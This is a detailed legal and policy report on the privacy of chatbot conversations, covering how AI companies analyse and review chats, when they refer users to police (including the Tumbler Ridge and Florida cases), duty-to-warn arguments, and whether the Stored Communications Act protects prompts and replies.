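In *Couture v. OpenAI*, filed in a California federal court on May 13, 2026, the plaintiff alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' queries and identifiers to Meta and Google in real time. Many websites use such code to measure their advertising. PPC Land (2026) reported that the proposed class covers everyone in the US who has visited the site. If the allegation is correct, users' words reached two advertising companies without a human reviewer's involvement.

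### Studying chats without reading them

Companies also want to know what people use chatbots for. Anthropic built a system called Clio, described by Alex Tamkin and colleagues in 2024, to answer this without having analysts read conversations. It works in stages:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and extracts a few features, such as the topic, leaving out personal details.
2. Software converts these short descriptions into numbers and groups similar ones together.
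3. Claude writes a title and summary for each group, with instructions to omit anything private.
4. The system drops groups that come from too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst would therefore see a heading such as "questions about hand and wrist pain", not the worker's message. Anthropic used Clio to study a million conversations from free and paid Claude accounts. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented chats whose topics the researchers knew.

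OpenAI took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues. According to Gordoni's *Are You Using This ChatGPT Hack?*, the study covered more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025. It excluded users who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Software removed personal information, and a language model then sorted the messages into categories, such as practical guidance or writing, so that no researcher had to read them. The researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgments on a public collection of chats.

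These methods protect the worker from a curious researcher, but her original chat stays on the company's servers for the usual period. During that time, a safety reviewer could open it or a court could demand it.

The protection also depends on a language model correctly identifying private information. Clio's minimum group size makes it unlikely that a summary describes one person, but doesn't mathematically guarantee that it won't. Someone who already knew a lot about a user might still learn more about them from a very specific group.

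The company can also trace the groups back to accounts. Anthropic's safety team used Clio to find and remove a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had looked like a violation. Clio is therefore private when used for research, but it can also be used for surveillance, though few people would object to its purpose in this case.

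OpenAI's promise about its usage study likewise applies only to the study. A contractor could have read some of the same conversations to rate the replies.

### Compared with email and cloud storage

Email and storage companies scan content too. Gmail checks messages for spam and malicious software, and large storage services use hash-matching to find known child abuse material. A person may then review flagged content. In 2022, *The New York Times* described a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. His phone copied the picture to Google's cloud, where Google's software flagged it. A reviewer agreed, and Google closed his account. The police later cleared him.

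These companies also reserve the right to look inside accounts. In 2014, Microsoft admitted it had searched a blogger's Hotmail account to find out who was leaking its software. After criticism, it said it would hand such cases to law enforcement instead of searching customers' mail itself. Google said in 2018 that nobody at the company reads users' Gmail except with the user's consent or for security purposes, such as investigating a bug or abuse.

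OpenAI's fourth reason for access, improving its models, has no close equivalent on Google's list. A chatbot company's product writes half of each conversation, so the company always has a reason to read both the user's messages and the replies. The product's role in the conversation may also affect whether the Stored Communications Act covers the chats.

In 2017, after years of complaints, Google stopped scanning Gmail messages to personalize ads. Meta and OpenAI have since started using chatbot conversations for that purpose.

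The closest parallel in email involved outside software developers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that employees of Return Path, a marketing company, had read about 8,000 emails to help train its software. The users had connected their inboxes to apps that worked with the company, and Return Path said its user agreements allowed the practice.

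## When do AI companies report users to the police unasked?

US federal law requires AI companies to report child sexual exploitation once they know about it. It doesn't require them to report threats of violence, but it lets them go to the police when they believe someone is in serious danger. Companies set their own thresholds for reporting these threats. OpenAI has lowered its threshold since June 2025, when it decided not to report a user who later killed eight people.

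### What a company must report

Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible. The report goes to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a child into sexual activity. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

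The statute doesn't require companies to look for the material, though most large ones do. It defines "provider" by the two kinds of service that the Stored Communications Act covers. Doubts about whether that act applies to chatbots therefore extend to the reporting duty, though OpenAI reports the material anyway.

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, up from about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. The number of users involved is probably lower, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same person or file and also counts follow-up reports. Google has published one figure for all its services, without a separate count for Gemini.

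### What a company may report

The Stored Communications Act generally bars the services it covers from voluntarily giving users' content to the government. Section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The provider may then disclose the content without a judge's approval, but it doesn't have to. An honest mistake about the emergency doesn't make the disclosure illegal.

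If the act turns out not to cover chatbots, the ban won't apply to AI companies, so they won't need the exception. They would be freer to report users, though still bound by their own promises and any other laws that apply.

Police can also ask a company to use the exception. OpenAI received 10 emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026.

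Even leaving aside reports of child abuse, OpenAI now seems to contact the authorities about users on its own initiative more often than governments demand to see what users wrote. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. In the previous six months, governments had made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts.

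### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI has published the most detail. In 2025, a reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. At the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, the company described its standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) by the Canadian law professor Michael Geist. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) leaves out "serious physical" from that standard.

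The more important change is that OpenAI's reviewers may now find such a risk, and refer the case, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. If the warehouse worker threatened her supervisor in a chat, the reviewer would consider the rest of the conversation and her earlier behavior, not just whether she had described a plan. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

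Anthropic has not published comparable criteria. Its policy on government requests allows it to disclose information without a legal demand if it believes that an emergency may result in "imminent physical harm or death" and that prompt disclosure may avert it. Google's general policy, which is not specific to Gemini, allows disclosure to prevent death or serious physical harm. Its examples include bomb threats, school shootings and suicide prevention.

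OpenAI treats threats of self-harm differently from threats to others. In August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and in its April 2026 statement it still mentioned the police only for harm to others. ChatGPT instead gives the user crisis lines and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it directs them to emergency help. The law would allow OpenAI to report such emergencies to the police, since the emergency exception covers danger to "any person", including the user.

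The number of people involved is one reason for the difference. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Police could not visit them all. An unexpected visit from armed officers can also be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

OpenAI has different rules for teenagers. If a parent has linked their account to their child's, the company may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, without showing them the conversation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2025 that the company would contact the authorities if a suicidal minor faced imminent harm and it couldn't reach the parents. The alerts sometimes fail, according to a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

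### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

OpenAI described the case most fully in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, from its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026). An automated system flagged the user's account in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not refer the case to the police.

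*The Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the Canadian police (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The *Journal* also reported that the user had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence, according to a summary in IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). British Columbia alleges that reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them, but no court has tested that allegation.

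The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the RCMP confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting.

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria, but she wrote that the company had begun revising the criteria several months earlier. If it loosened them before the shooting, it apparently didn't go back and apply them to this account. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon later asked OpenAI to recheck the past year's flagged conversations, and that he said Altman had told him a reassessment was already under way.

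OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with the Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols, Solomon said in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

In June, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, an online safety bill that would require crisis protocols for chatbot conversations involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

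British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that the company is also fighting a demand for documents from the province's privacy commissioner.

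On September 21, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a California federal court. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), this is the 38th Tumbler Ridge case filed there, after 37 by families. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a new school, among other costs.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. In a motion unsealed on December 7, it says ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures support its claim that the model didn't simply go along with her. But they may also help the plaintiffs, who can argue that the company should have realized from so many refusals that something was wrong.

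On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations sealed and ordered their release on December 8 with narrow redactions, according to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*.

### The Florida arrest

The messages in the Florida case were much more explicit. At 5:10 a.m. on September 26, 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that she had got a new gun that day and that this was the "last chance". *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the messages, which appear in the arrest report.

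According to the arrest report, Anthropic's automated systems flagged the messages and passed them to human reviewers, who alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at her home. The sheriff later said she had told them she used AI like a "diary".

Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled her conversation (Tech Times UK, *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*, 2026). It has confirmed only its general practices, and hasn't said whether it relied on its emergency policy in this case.

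Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. When Antipov (2026) reported on the case in October in *Ваш «личный» чат с ИИ может дойти до полиции*, she had not been convicted and was due in court in November.

The Florida statute covers threats sent where another person may view them. If she thought of the chat as a diary, her lawyers could argue that she never meant anyone to see the messages. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic tells users its staff may review conversations. Whether writing a message was a crime could therefore depend partly on the company's right to read it.

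### The argument over a duty to warn

The lawsuits against OpenAI rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. British Columbia wants to extend that duty to AI companies, which no court has done.

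OpenAI says it doesn't have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI does differ from a therapist, who knows the patient, has professional training and has agreed to treat them. But it can search millions of conversations for warning signs, and it already has people who decide when to call the police. The province argues that by publicly taking on this task, the company also took on a duty to do it carefully. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that in September OpenAI also denied having a duty to warn, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

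The case for requiring companies to report users is that a warning might save lives. After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC pointed out that restricting young people's access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behavior. But a warning may not prevent an attack. In *Tarasoff*, the therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody knows what the RCMP would have done if it had received a report in June 2025 about the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

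False alarms are the main practical objection. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and an automated check catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the obvious mistakes, but they can't easily tell a violent fantasy from a plan. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), cybersecurity law expert Emily Laidlaw said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

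OpenAI has not published an error rate for its referrals to law enforcement. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it didn't disclose how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to including these figures.

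A referral can lead to a user's detention. In a case that OpenAI cited as a success, the company told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators couldn't see whether he was making plans or responding to something the chatbot had written.

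A duty to warn could also make companies too quick to report users to the police. A company that stays silent may face dozens of lawsuits if someone dies, while an innocent user reported in good faith will usually struggle to sue. The company can therefore protect itself by reporting doubtful cases.

Fear of being reported could also stop people from seeking help. Someone who has violent thoughts but would never act on them might benefit from talking about them, and the best outcome might be for the chatbot to persuade them to see a therapist. There is little direct evidence of how many users would stop confiding in a chatbot, but many already use one to discuss things they are embarrassed to tell a person.

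Critics also object to private companies doing police work. OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to look for and when to report it, without a judge's approval, and they can change their criteria at any time. Geist argues that companies should be required to disclose more about these practices, not to report more users. Owen and Hayes (2026) warn in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that compulsory monitoring and reporting would raise concerns about privacy and constitutional rights. They would rather regulate how companies design chatbots.

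A narrow duty to report explicit threats against identifiable targets would avoid some of these problems. It would probably have covered the alleged Florida messages, which Anthropic reportedly referred to police without being required to. But if OpenAI's account is accurate, it might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge case, in which reviewers found no imminent plan. A duty broad enough to cover that case would also cover many people who write about violence but never commit it.

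### When a company's scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so it doesn't normally apply if Anthropic scans a conversation for its own reasons and gives it to a sheriff. Courts call such a scan a private search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the police may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go beyond it.

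A private search can become a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts generally ask whether the government knew of and encouraged the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or was pursuing its own interests. They have usually found that email companies were not government agents, because the companies have their own reasons to keep child abuse material off their services, and the federal statute requires them to report what they find but not to search for it.

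Courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open files that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's hash-matching software had identified four email attachments as child abuse images, but no employee had opened them. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the police needed a warrant to look at them. Two other federal appeals courts have allowed officers to open such files without one.

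Human review can therefore weaken a user's legal position. If Anthropic's reviewers read the Florida messages first, deputies could argue that they learned nothing new by reading the same messages. They would have a weaker argument for opening the rest of her account without a warrant.

A law that made companies scan for threats could change this. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules had required some tests and encouraged others. Defendants could similarly argue that an AI company's compulsory scan was a government search without a warrant, and ask the court to exclude the evidence. That argument would be weaker if the law only required companies to report what they already knew. If a US agency asked an AI company to recheck a year of flagged conversations, as Canada's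 minister asked OpenAI to do, a defendant would have a stronger argument that the company was searching on the government's behalf.

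## Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbot conversations?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) probably covers chatbot conversations, but the question is still open. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported court decision squarely addressing it by mid-2026. The SCA protects what people write only when certain kinds of service hold it, and Congress defined those services in 1986. Chatbots fit some of the definitions well. They are a harder case than email mainly because the company runs the program the user writes to and often uses the conversations for its own purposes.

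### What Congress passed in 1986

In the mid-1980s, people and businesses were starting to keep messages and records on other companies' computers, where US law hardly protected them, and it was unclear whether the Fourth Amendment covered them. Pell and Salgado (2024) write in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that Congress worried that customers might avoid useful new services, that companies might not develop them, that strangers might get access to other people's communications, and that privacy would gradually erode.

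Congress responded with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the SCA. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* explains that the SCA governs stored messages, while another part of the act, the Wiretap Act, governs the interception of messages in real time. The SCA borrows many of the Wiretap Act's definitions.

Two sections of the SCA matter most for chatbots:

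- **Section 2702** limits what a covered service may disclose. It may not knowingly give the content of a user's communications to anyone unless an exception applies. The exceptions include consent, certain emergencies and government demands that comply with section 2703. The rule for metadata is looser, because it bars disclosure only to the government.
- **Section 2703** sets out what the government needs to make a covered service hand over data. Depending on the data, this may be a warrant, a court order or a subpoena.

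The Stored Communications Act has no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits, so courts have generally refused to enforce those that require email companies and social networks to hand over the content of people's messages.

Section 2702 applies only to services offered to the public. If the warehouse worker's employer ran a chatbot for staff on its own servers, the Act would not stop the employer from disclosing her chats.

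### The definitions, applied to a prompt and a reply

An electronic communication service (ECS), such as email, gives users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". ChatGPT also lets the worker send and receive text, and the definition of an electronic communication covers almost any transfer of writing, images or data over a network.

OpenAI may not count as an electronic communication service (ECS) because ChatGPT exchanges messages only with its users, whereas an email company carries messages between other people. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court held that receiving messages from customers did not make Amazon an ECS. Another federal court reached the same result in 2005 for JetBlue, an airline that took bookings through its website. A judge could similarly decide that OpenAI uses a communication service but doesn't provide one. OpenAI has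 a better argument than an airline, though, because the conversation is its product, not a step in selling something else.

Even if ChatGPT is an ECS, section 2702 protects only content in "electronic storage", which covers only two kinds of storage. The first is "temporary, intermediate storage" that is incidental to transmission, such as when an email waits on a server for delivery. The second is storage "for purposes of backup protection". Once ChatGPT has answered the worker, delivery is over, so her saved chat would have to count as a backup to qualify.

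Courts disagree about what counts as a backup. Pell and Salgado note that two federal appeals courts have included copies that a provider keeps so the user can return to them. But one of those courts, in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), also remarked that messages are not a backup if the provider's server is the only place the user keeps them. In 2012, South Carolina's highest court held that webmail a user had already opened was not in electronic storage. Chat histories might therefore not count as backups, because the provider often has the only complete copy.

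A remote computing service (RCS) offers the public "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system". This definition fits a chatbot better. The Senate's 1986 report on the bill described businesses that sent their records to remote computers for processing. The worker likewise sends text to OpenAI for processing, and OpenAI then stores the conversation for her.

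The RCS rule also doesn't require content to be in "electronic storage." It covers content that the service carries or maintains on the customer's behalf, including content "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. That phrase describes a chatbot's reply almost exactly, although Congress wasn't thinking of language models when it wrote the rule.

Finally, "contents" includes any "information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The worker's question and ChatGPT's answer clearly qualify. The definition may also cover the classifier labels that OpenAI counts as metadata, since a label such as "medical" is information about the chat's substance. If so, the stricter rule for content would apply to those labels.

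### The case for coverage

*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, compares a chat with a visit to a website in response to the common objection that talking to a chatbot isn't communication because nobody is at the other end. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that data passing between a browser and a website's own server are electronic communications, even though a machine answers. Courts have disagreed more about what counts as content, but they have included search queries and text typed into forms.

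Pell and Salgado (2026) reach the same conclusion from the law's history in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. In a passage that Pfefferkorn quotes, they argue that an electronic communication doesn't require a second person. Congress also wanted to protect customers who uploaded data for their own use, so a prompt qualifies even if only a computer reads it.

These arguments overcome the objection that no person is on the other end, but they don't prove that the company is a covered service. Many of the website cases concerned interception, and a message, such as an order placed with Amazon, can be an electronic communication even if the website that receives it is not an ECS. The RCS definition, which refers to processing, is therefore the stronger basis for coverage.

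The federal government also appears to think that the Act applies. A Homeland Security agent cited section 2703 in a warrant application for a ChatGPT user's records. Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied the language from a template for email. The agent cited the rules for both kinds of service without identifying which kind OpenAI was. The application is evidence of how investigators behave, but it would carry little weight with a judge interpreting the Act's definitions.

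Practicing lawyers mostly expect the Act to cover chatbot conversations. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarizes a panel at a 2026 privacy conference whose members agreed that many chatbots are probably both an electronic communication service (ECS) and a remote computing service (RCS). They acknowledged that a court might decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated.

Colorado Lawyer also concludes that the Act probably blocks civil subpoenas to chatbot companies. It relies partly on *Frank v. Gaos*, a suit over Google's sharing of search queries, and infers from the settlement that queries are protected content. This inference is weak because companies settle for many reasons. In 2019, the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider whether the plaintiffs had a right to sue, and did not decide what the Act covers.

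### Is the provider the intended recipient?

Section 2702 lets a service disclose a message with the consent of the sender or of "an addressee or intended recipient". This rule is easy to apply to email. If the worker emails her sister about her hand, her sister can forward the message to anyone or permit Google to release it. Google only carries the email and can't consent for either of them.

If she types the same words into ChatGPT, the intended recipient might be OpenAI. The Act would then let OpenAI disclose her prompt by giving its own consent. The reply might have even less protection, because OpenAI's model wrote it and the company could claim to be the sender. A reply about numb fingers and a supervisor who refuses lighter work would reveal most of what she had asked.

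Some judges may find this view natural. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, Judge Sidney Stein said that ChatGPT users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company, according to the National Law Review. He was deciding what OpenAI had to produce as evidence, not who the intended recipient was under the SCA, but a lawyer could cite the remark to support the argument.

The best reply comes from the RCS rule. Every company that stores or processes customers' data receives the data from them. If receiving data made the company an intended recipient, it could always consent to disclosing its customers' files, and the rule would protect nobody. Congress also said that "the subscriber in the case of" an RCS can consent, which would make little sense if the provider could already do so. The worker is the subscriber to her personal account.

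This reply helps much less if a court decides that ChatGPT is only an ECS. The worker would then have to argue that she was addressing a program and not the company that runs it. Many people think of chatbots that way, but the program receives messages only through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI tells users that its staff may read their chats.

### *Snap v. Superior Court*

Most of the argument about companies' own use of customers' content comes from a murder case. Prosecutors in San Diego charged Adrian Pina with killing his brother Samuel in 2021. Pina's lawyers subpoenaed Snap, which runs Snapchat, and Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram. They wanted about two years of Samuel's posts and messages, which they hoped would show that he had been violent.

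Snap and Meta replied that the Act barred them from disclosing the content. They would have complied with a search warrant, but the defense couldn't apply for one. The prosecutor could have applied. She didn't oppose Pina's request, but she called it a "fishing expedition" and was unwilling to seek the records herself.

The California Court of Appeal ruled for Pina in *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024). It held that the Act doesn't protect content that a company may also use for its own business. Snap and Meta would have to send the records to the trial judge, not directly to Pina, and the judge would decide which were relevant.

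The court reached this result separately for each kind of service. The Act binds an ECS only while it holds content for delivery or as a backup. Snap and Meta held Samuel's messages for those reasons but also for their own purposes, and the court concluded that this "dual purpose" meant the Act did not cover the messages.

For an RCS, the court relied on section 2702(a)(2)(B), which covers content only if the provider holds it "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" to the customer and "is not authorized to access the contents" to provide other services. Snap's users had agreed to let the company review their content "at any time and for any reason" and analyze it to improve its services and develop new ones.

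This theory had been circulating for some years. In a 2020 case about Facebook, California's chief justice at the time, Tani Cantil-Sakauye, explained it in a separate opinion and suggested that lower courts consider it. She doubted that most companies would start voluntarily disclosing users' messages if courts accepted it, because doing so would hurt their business. She also thought such a ruling might finally push Congress to update the Act.

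### The replies to *Snap*

Pell and Salgado objected that no other court had held anything like this. Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado spent 13 years directing Google's work on law enforcement requests and security. They argue that a provider can keep a message both as a backup and for another reason. The definition of electronic storage does not require backup to be the only purpose. Congress used the word "solely" in the RCS rule but not in the ECS one.

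The court's reading of the RCS rule is easier to defend, though the rule is badly worded. Snap argued, and Pell and Salgado agree, that the "solely" requirement applies only when the "if" clause is met. On this reading, once users have authorized the company to use their content for other services, the Act protects that content even if the company doesn't hold it solely for storage or processing. The court said that this made little sense, and it would be odd to impose an extra condition only on users who had given the company less access.

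Pell and Salgado make a better argument: scanning files for malware, choosing ads and looking for illegal material are all computer "processing", so a company that does these things is not providing some other service. They also warn that nearly every modern provider has permission to examine content for some purpose of its own. If a malware scan ended the Act's protection, very little email would still be protected.

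Privacy groups made similar arguments to the California Supreme Court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), joined by the Center for Democracy & Technology and Mozilla, said that people can reasonably expect a provider not to disclose their messages even though it can access them. In its own brief, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that California's privacy statute would not fill the gap.

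Defense lawyers have a serious complaint about the usual reading of the Act. The police can get a dead man's messages with a warrant, but the person accused of killing him can't get them with a subpoena, even if they would help the defense. The trial judge in Pina's case was troubled by this and asked whether the companies would have objected to a request from the police. A court could address this unfairness by making an exception for defendants' subpoenas. The theory in *Snap* goes much further, because it removes the Act's protection no matter who seeks the messages.

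The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case on September 18, 2024, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. The case was still undecided on September 8, 2026, when At the Lectern's *The court's docket still has some old undecided cases* (2026) listed it among the ten oldest of its kind and noted that the court had not yet sent the letter that precedes oral argument. While the review is pending, lawyers can cite the Court of Appeal's decision, but it doesn't bind trial judges. Federal courts would be free to disagree even with the state's highest court, because the SCA is a federal statute.

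In a similar case in Oregon, a man charged with murder subpoenaed Meta for records, but a trial judge blocked the subpoena. The man argued that the Act violated his constitutional right to obtain evidence if it kept the records from him. In its *Amicus Brief* (2026), the United States supported the trial judge and warned that such subpoenas could expose the communications of victims, witnesses and federal officers. In June, the Oregon Supreme Court declined in *Oregon v. Ayon-Urbano* (2026) to order Meta to produce the records "on this record at this time", leaving the question open.

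### A provider that trains on chats

If other courts adopted the reasoning in *Snap*, the worker's free ChatGPT account would probably lose the Act's protection, because OpenAI is allowed to use her chats to improve its models unless she opts out. Snap's users had given Snap much the same permission.

Opting out of training would help her but might not be enough. OpenAI could still open her chat to investigate abuse or answer a support request, and it may use conversations to personalize ads. A court that took the broadest view of *Snap* could treat any of these as a business purpose. A court that took a narrower view might accept safety checks and object only to advertising and training.

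Either view would produce strange results. Two people could ask ChatGPT the same question and have different legal protection because one had changed a setting that the other had never noticed.

A court could also reject *Snap* for ordinary scanning and still decide that training goes too far, because the RCS rule refers to services provided to "such subscriber or customer". A spam filter that scans the worker's email protects her own inbox. Training on her chat helps OpenAI build a model for hundreds of millions of other people, and she may have stopped using ChatGPT before that model is released, so it is difficult to describe training as processing her data for her.

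OpenAI could reply that improving the model is part of the service, since users expect it to get better. This is plausible for work on the current product but less convincing for a future model that OpenAI will sell to other customers.

Business accounts have a stronger claim to protection under the Act, because OpenAI doesn't train on their content by default. But the employer is the subscriber, and the subscriber to a remote computing service may consent to disclosure. If she had written about her supervisor in her workplace account, her employer could let OpenAI give the chat to someone else.

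A privacy policy may also weaken the Act's protection by serving as evidence that users consented to disclosure. The House committee that considered the 1986 bill wrote that users could consent by continuing to use a service whose published rules allowed disclosure. OpenAI's policy allows several kinds of disclosure, and the company has argued in a different privacy suit that a user consented by accepting its terms. A court might therefore find that the Act covers ChatGPT but that users have agreed to some disclosures it would otherwise forbid.

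### Email, cloud files and chats compared

| Part of the Act | Email | File in cloud storage | Chatbot prompt | Chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECS | Yes | Possibly, if the service lets users share files | Disputed | Disputed |
| Electronic storage | Yes before the recipient opens it, disputed afterwards | Doubtful if it is the only copy | Disputed once the model has answered | Disputed once the user has received it |
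| RCS | Often, once the recipient has opened it | Yes | Probably | Probably, as the product of processing |
| Who can consent to disclosure | Sender or recipient | Subscriber | User, and arguably the provider | User, and arguably the provider |
| "Solely" for storage or processing | Doubtful if the provider uses mail for ads | Easiest to show if the customer holds the encryption key | Doubtful if the provider trains on chats | Doubtful if the provider trains on chats |

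The same company can be an ECS for one message and an RCS for another. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as ECSs for unopened private messages and as RCSs for opened ones. It concluded that the Act protected both kinds of message from a civil subpoena.

Chat logs have no clear equivalent of an unopened message. ChatGPT processes the worker's prompt within seconds, and the reply appears on her screen as the model writes it. So almost everything in her history is like opened mail, for which the remote computing service (RCS) rule matters most.

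Cloud storage fits what Congress had in mind for that rule. If the worker uploads a scanned doctor's letter to Dropbox, the company stores it for her and has no part in writing it. If she encrypts it first, Dropbox can't use the contents for anything but storage. A chatbot provider is still processing text on her behalf when its chatbot reads her prompt to answer it. The legal difficulty begins when the provider reuses the text for its own purposes.

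### What depends on the answer

If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI must refuse a civil subpoena for the worker's conversation unless she or someone else entitled to consent agrees to the disclosure. Her employer's lawyers would have to ask her for it, which would give her a chance to object. If the Act doesn't apply, they could subpoena OpenAI directly. Pell and Salgado warn that people in divorce, contract and defamation cases could do the same, even to get the messages of someone who isn't involved in the lawsuit.

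Courts are already handling requests for ChatGPT records. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a man's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In June, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) reported that a New York judge had blocked a subpoena because the chats were legal research for a lawsuit. That reason would not apply to a health question, such as one about numb fingers.

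Coverage would also limit when companies can voluntarily share chats. A covered provider can't sell the content of a conversation to a data broker without valid consent, and section 2707 lets users sue a provider that knowingly breaks this rule. If the Act doesn't apply, users would have to rely on other privacy laws and the company's own promises.

Even if the Act covers a chat, it may not require police to get a warrant. Section 2703 requires one for content that an ECS has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older content, and for content held by an RCS, it also allows a subpoena or a court order if the government notifies the user. If the worker's chat counts only as RCS content, the statute would let police use either of these weaker demands from the first day.

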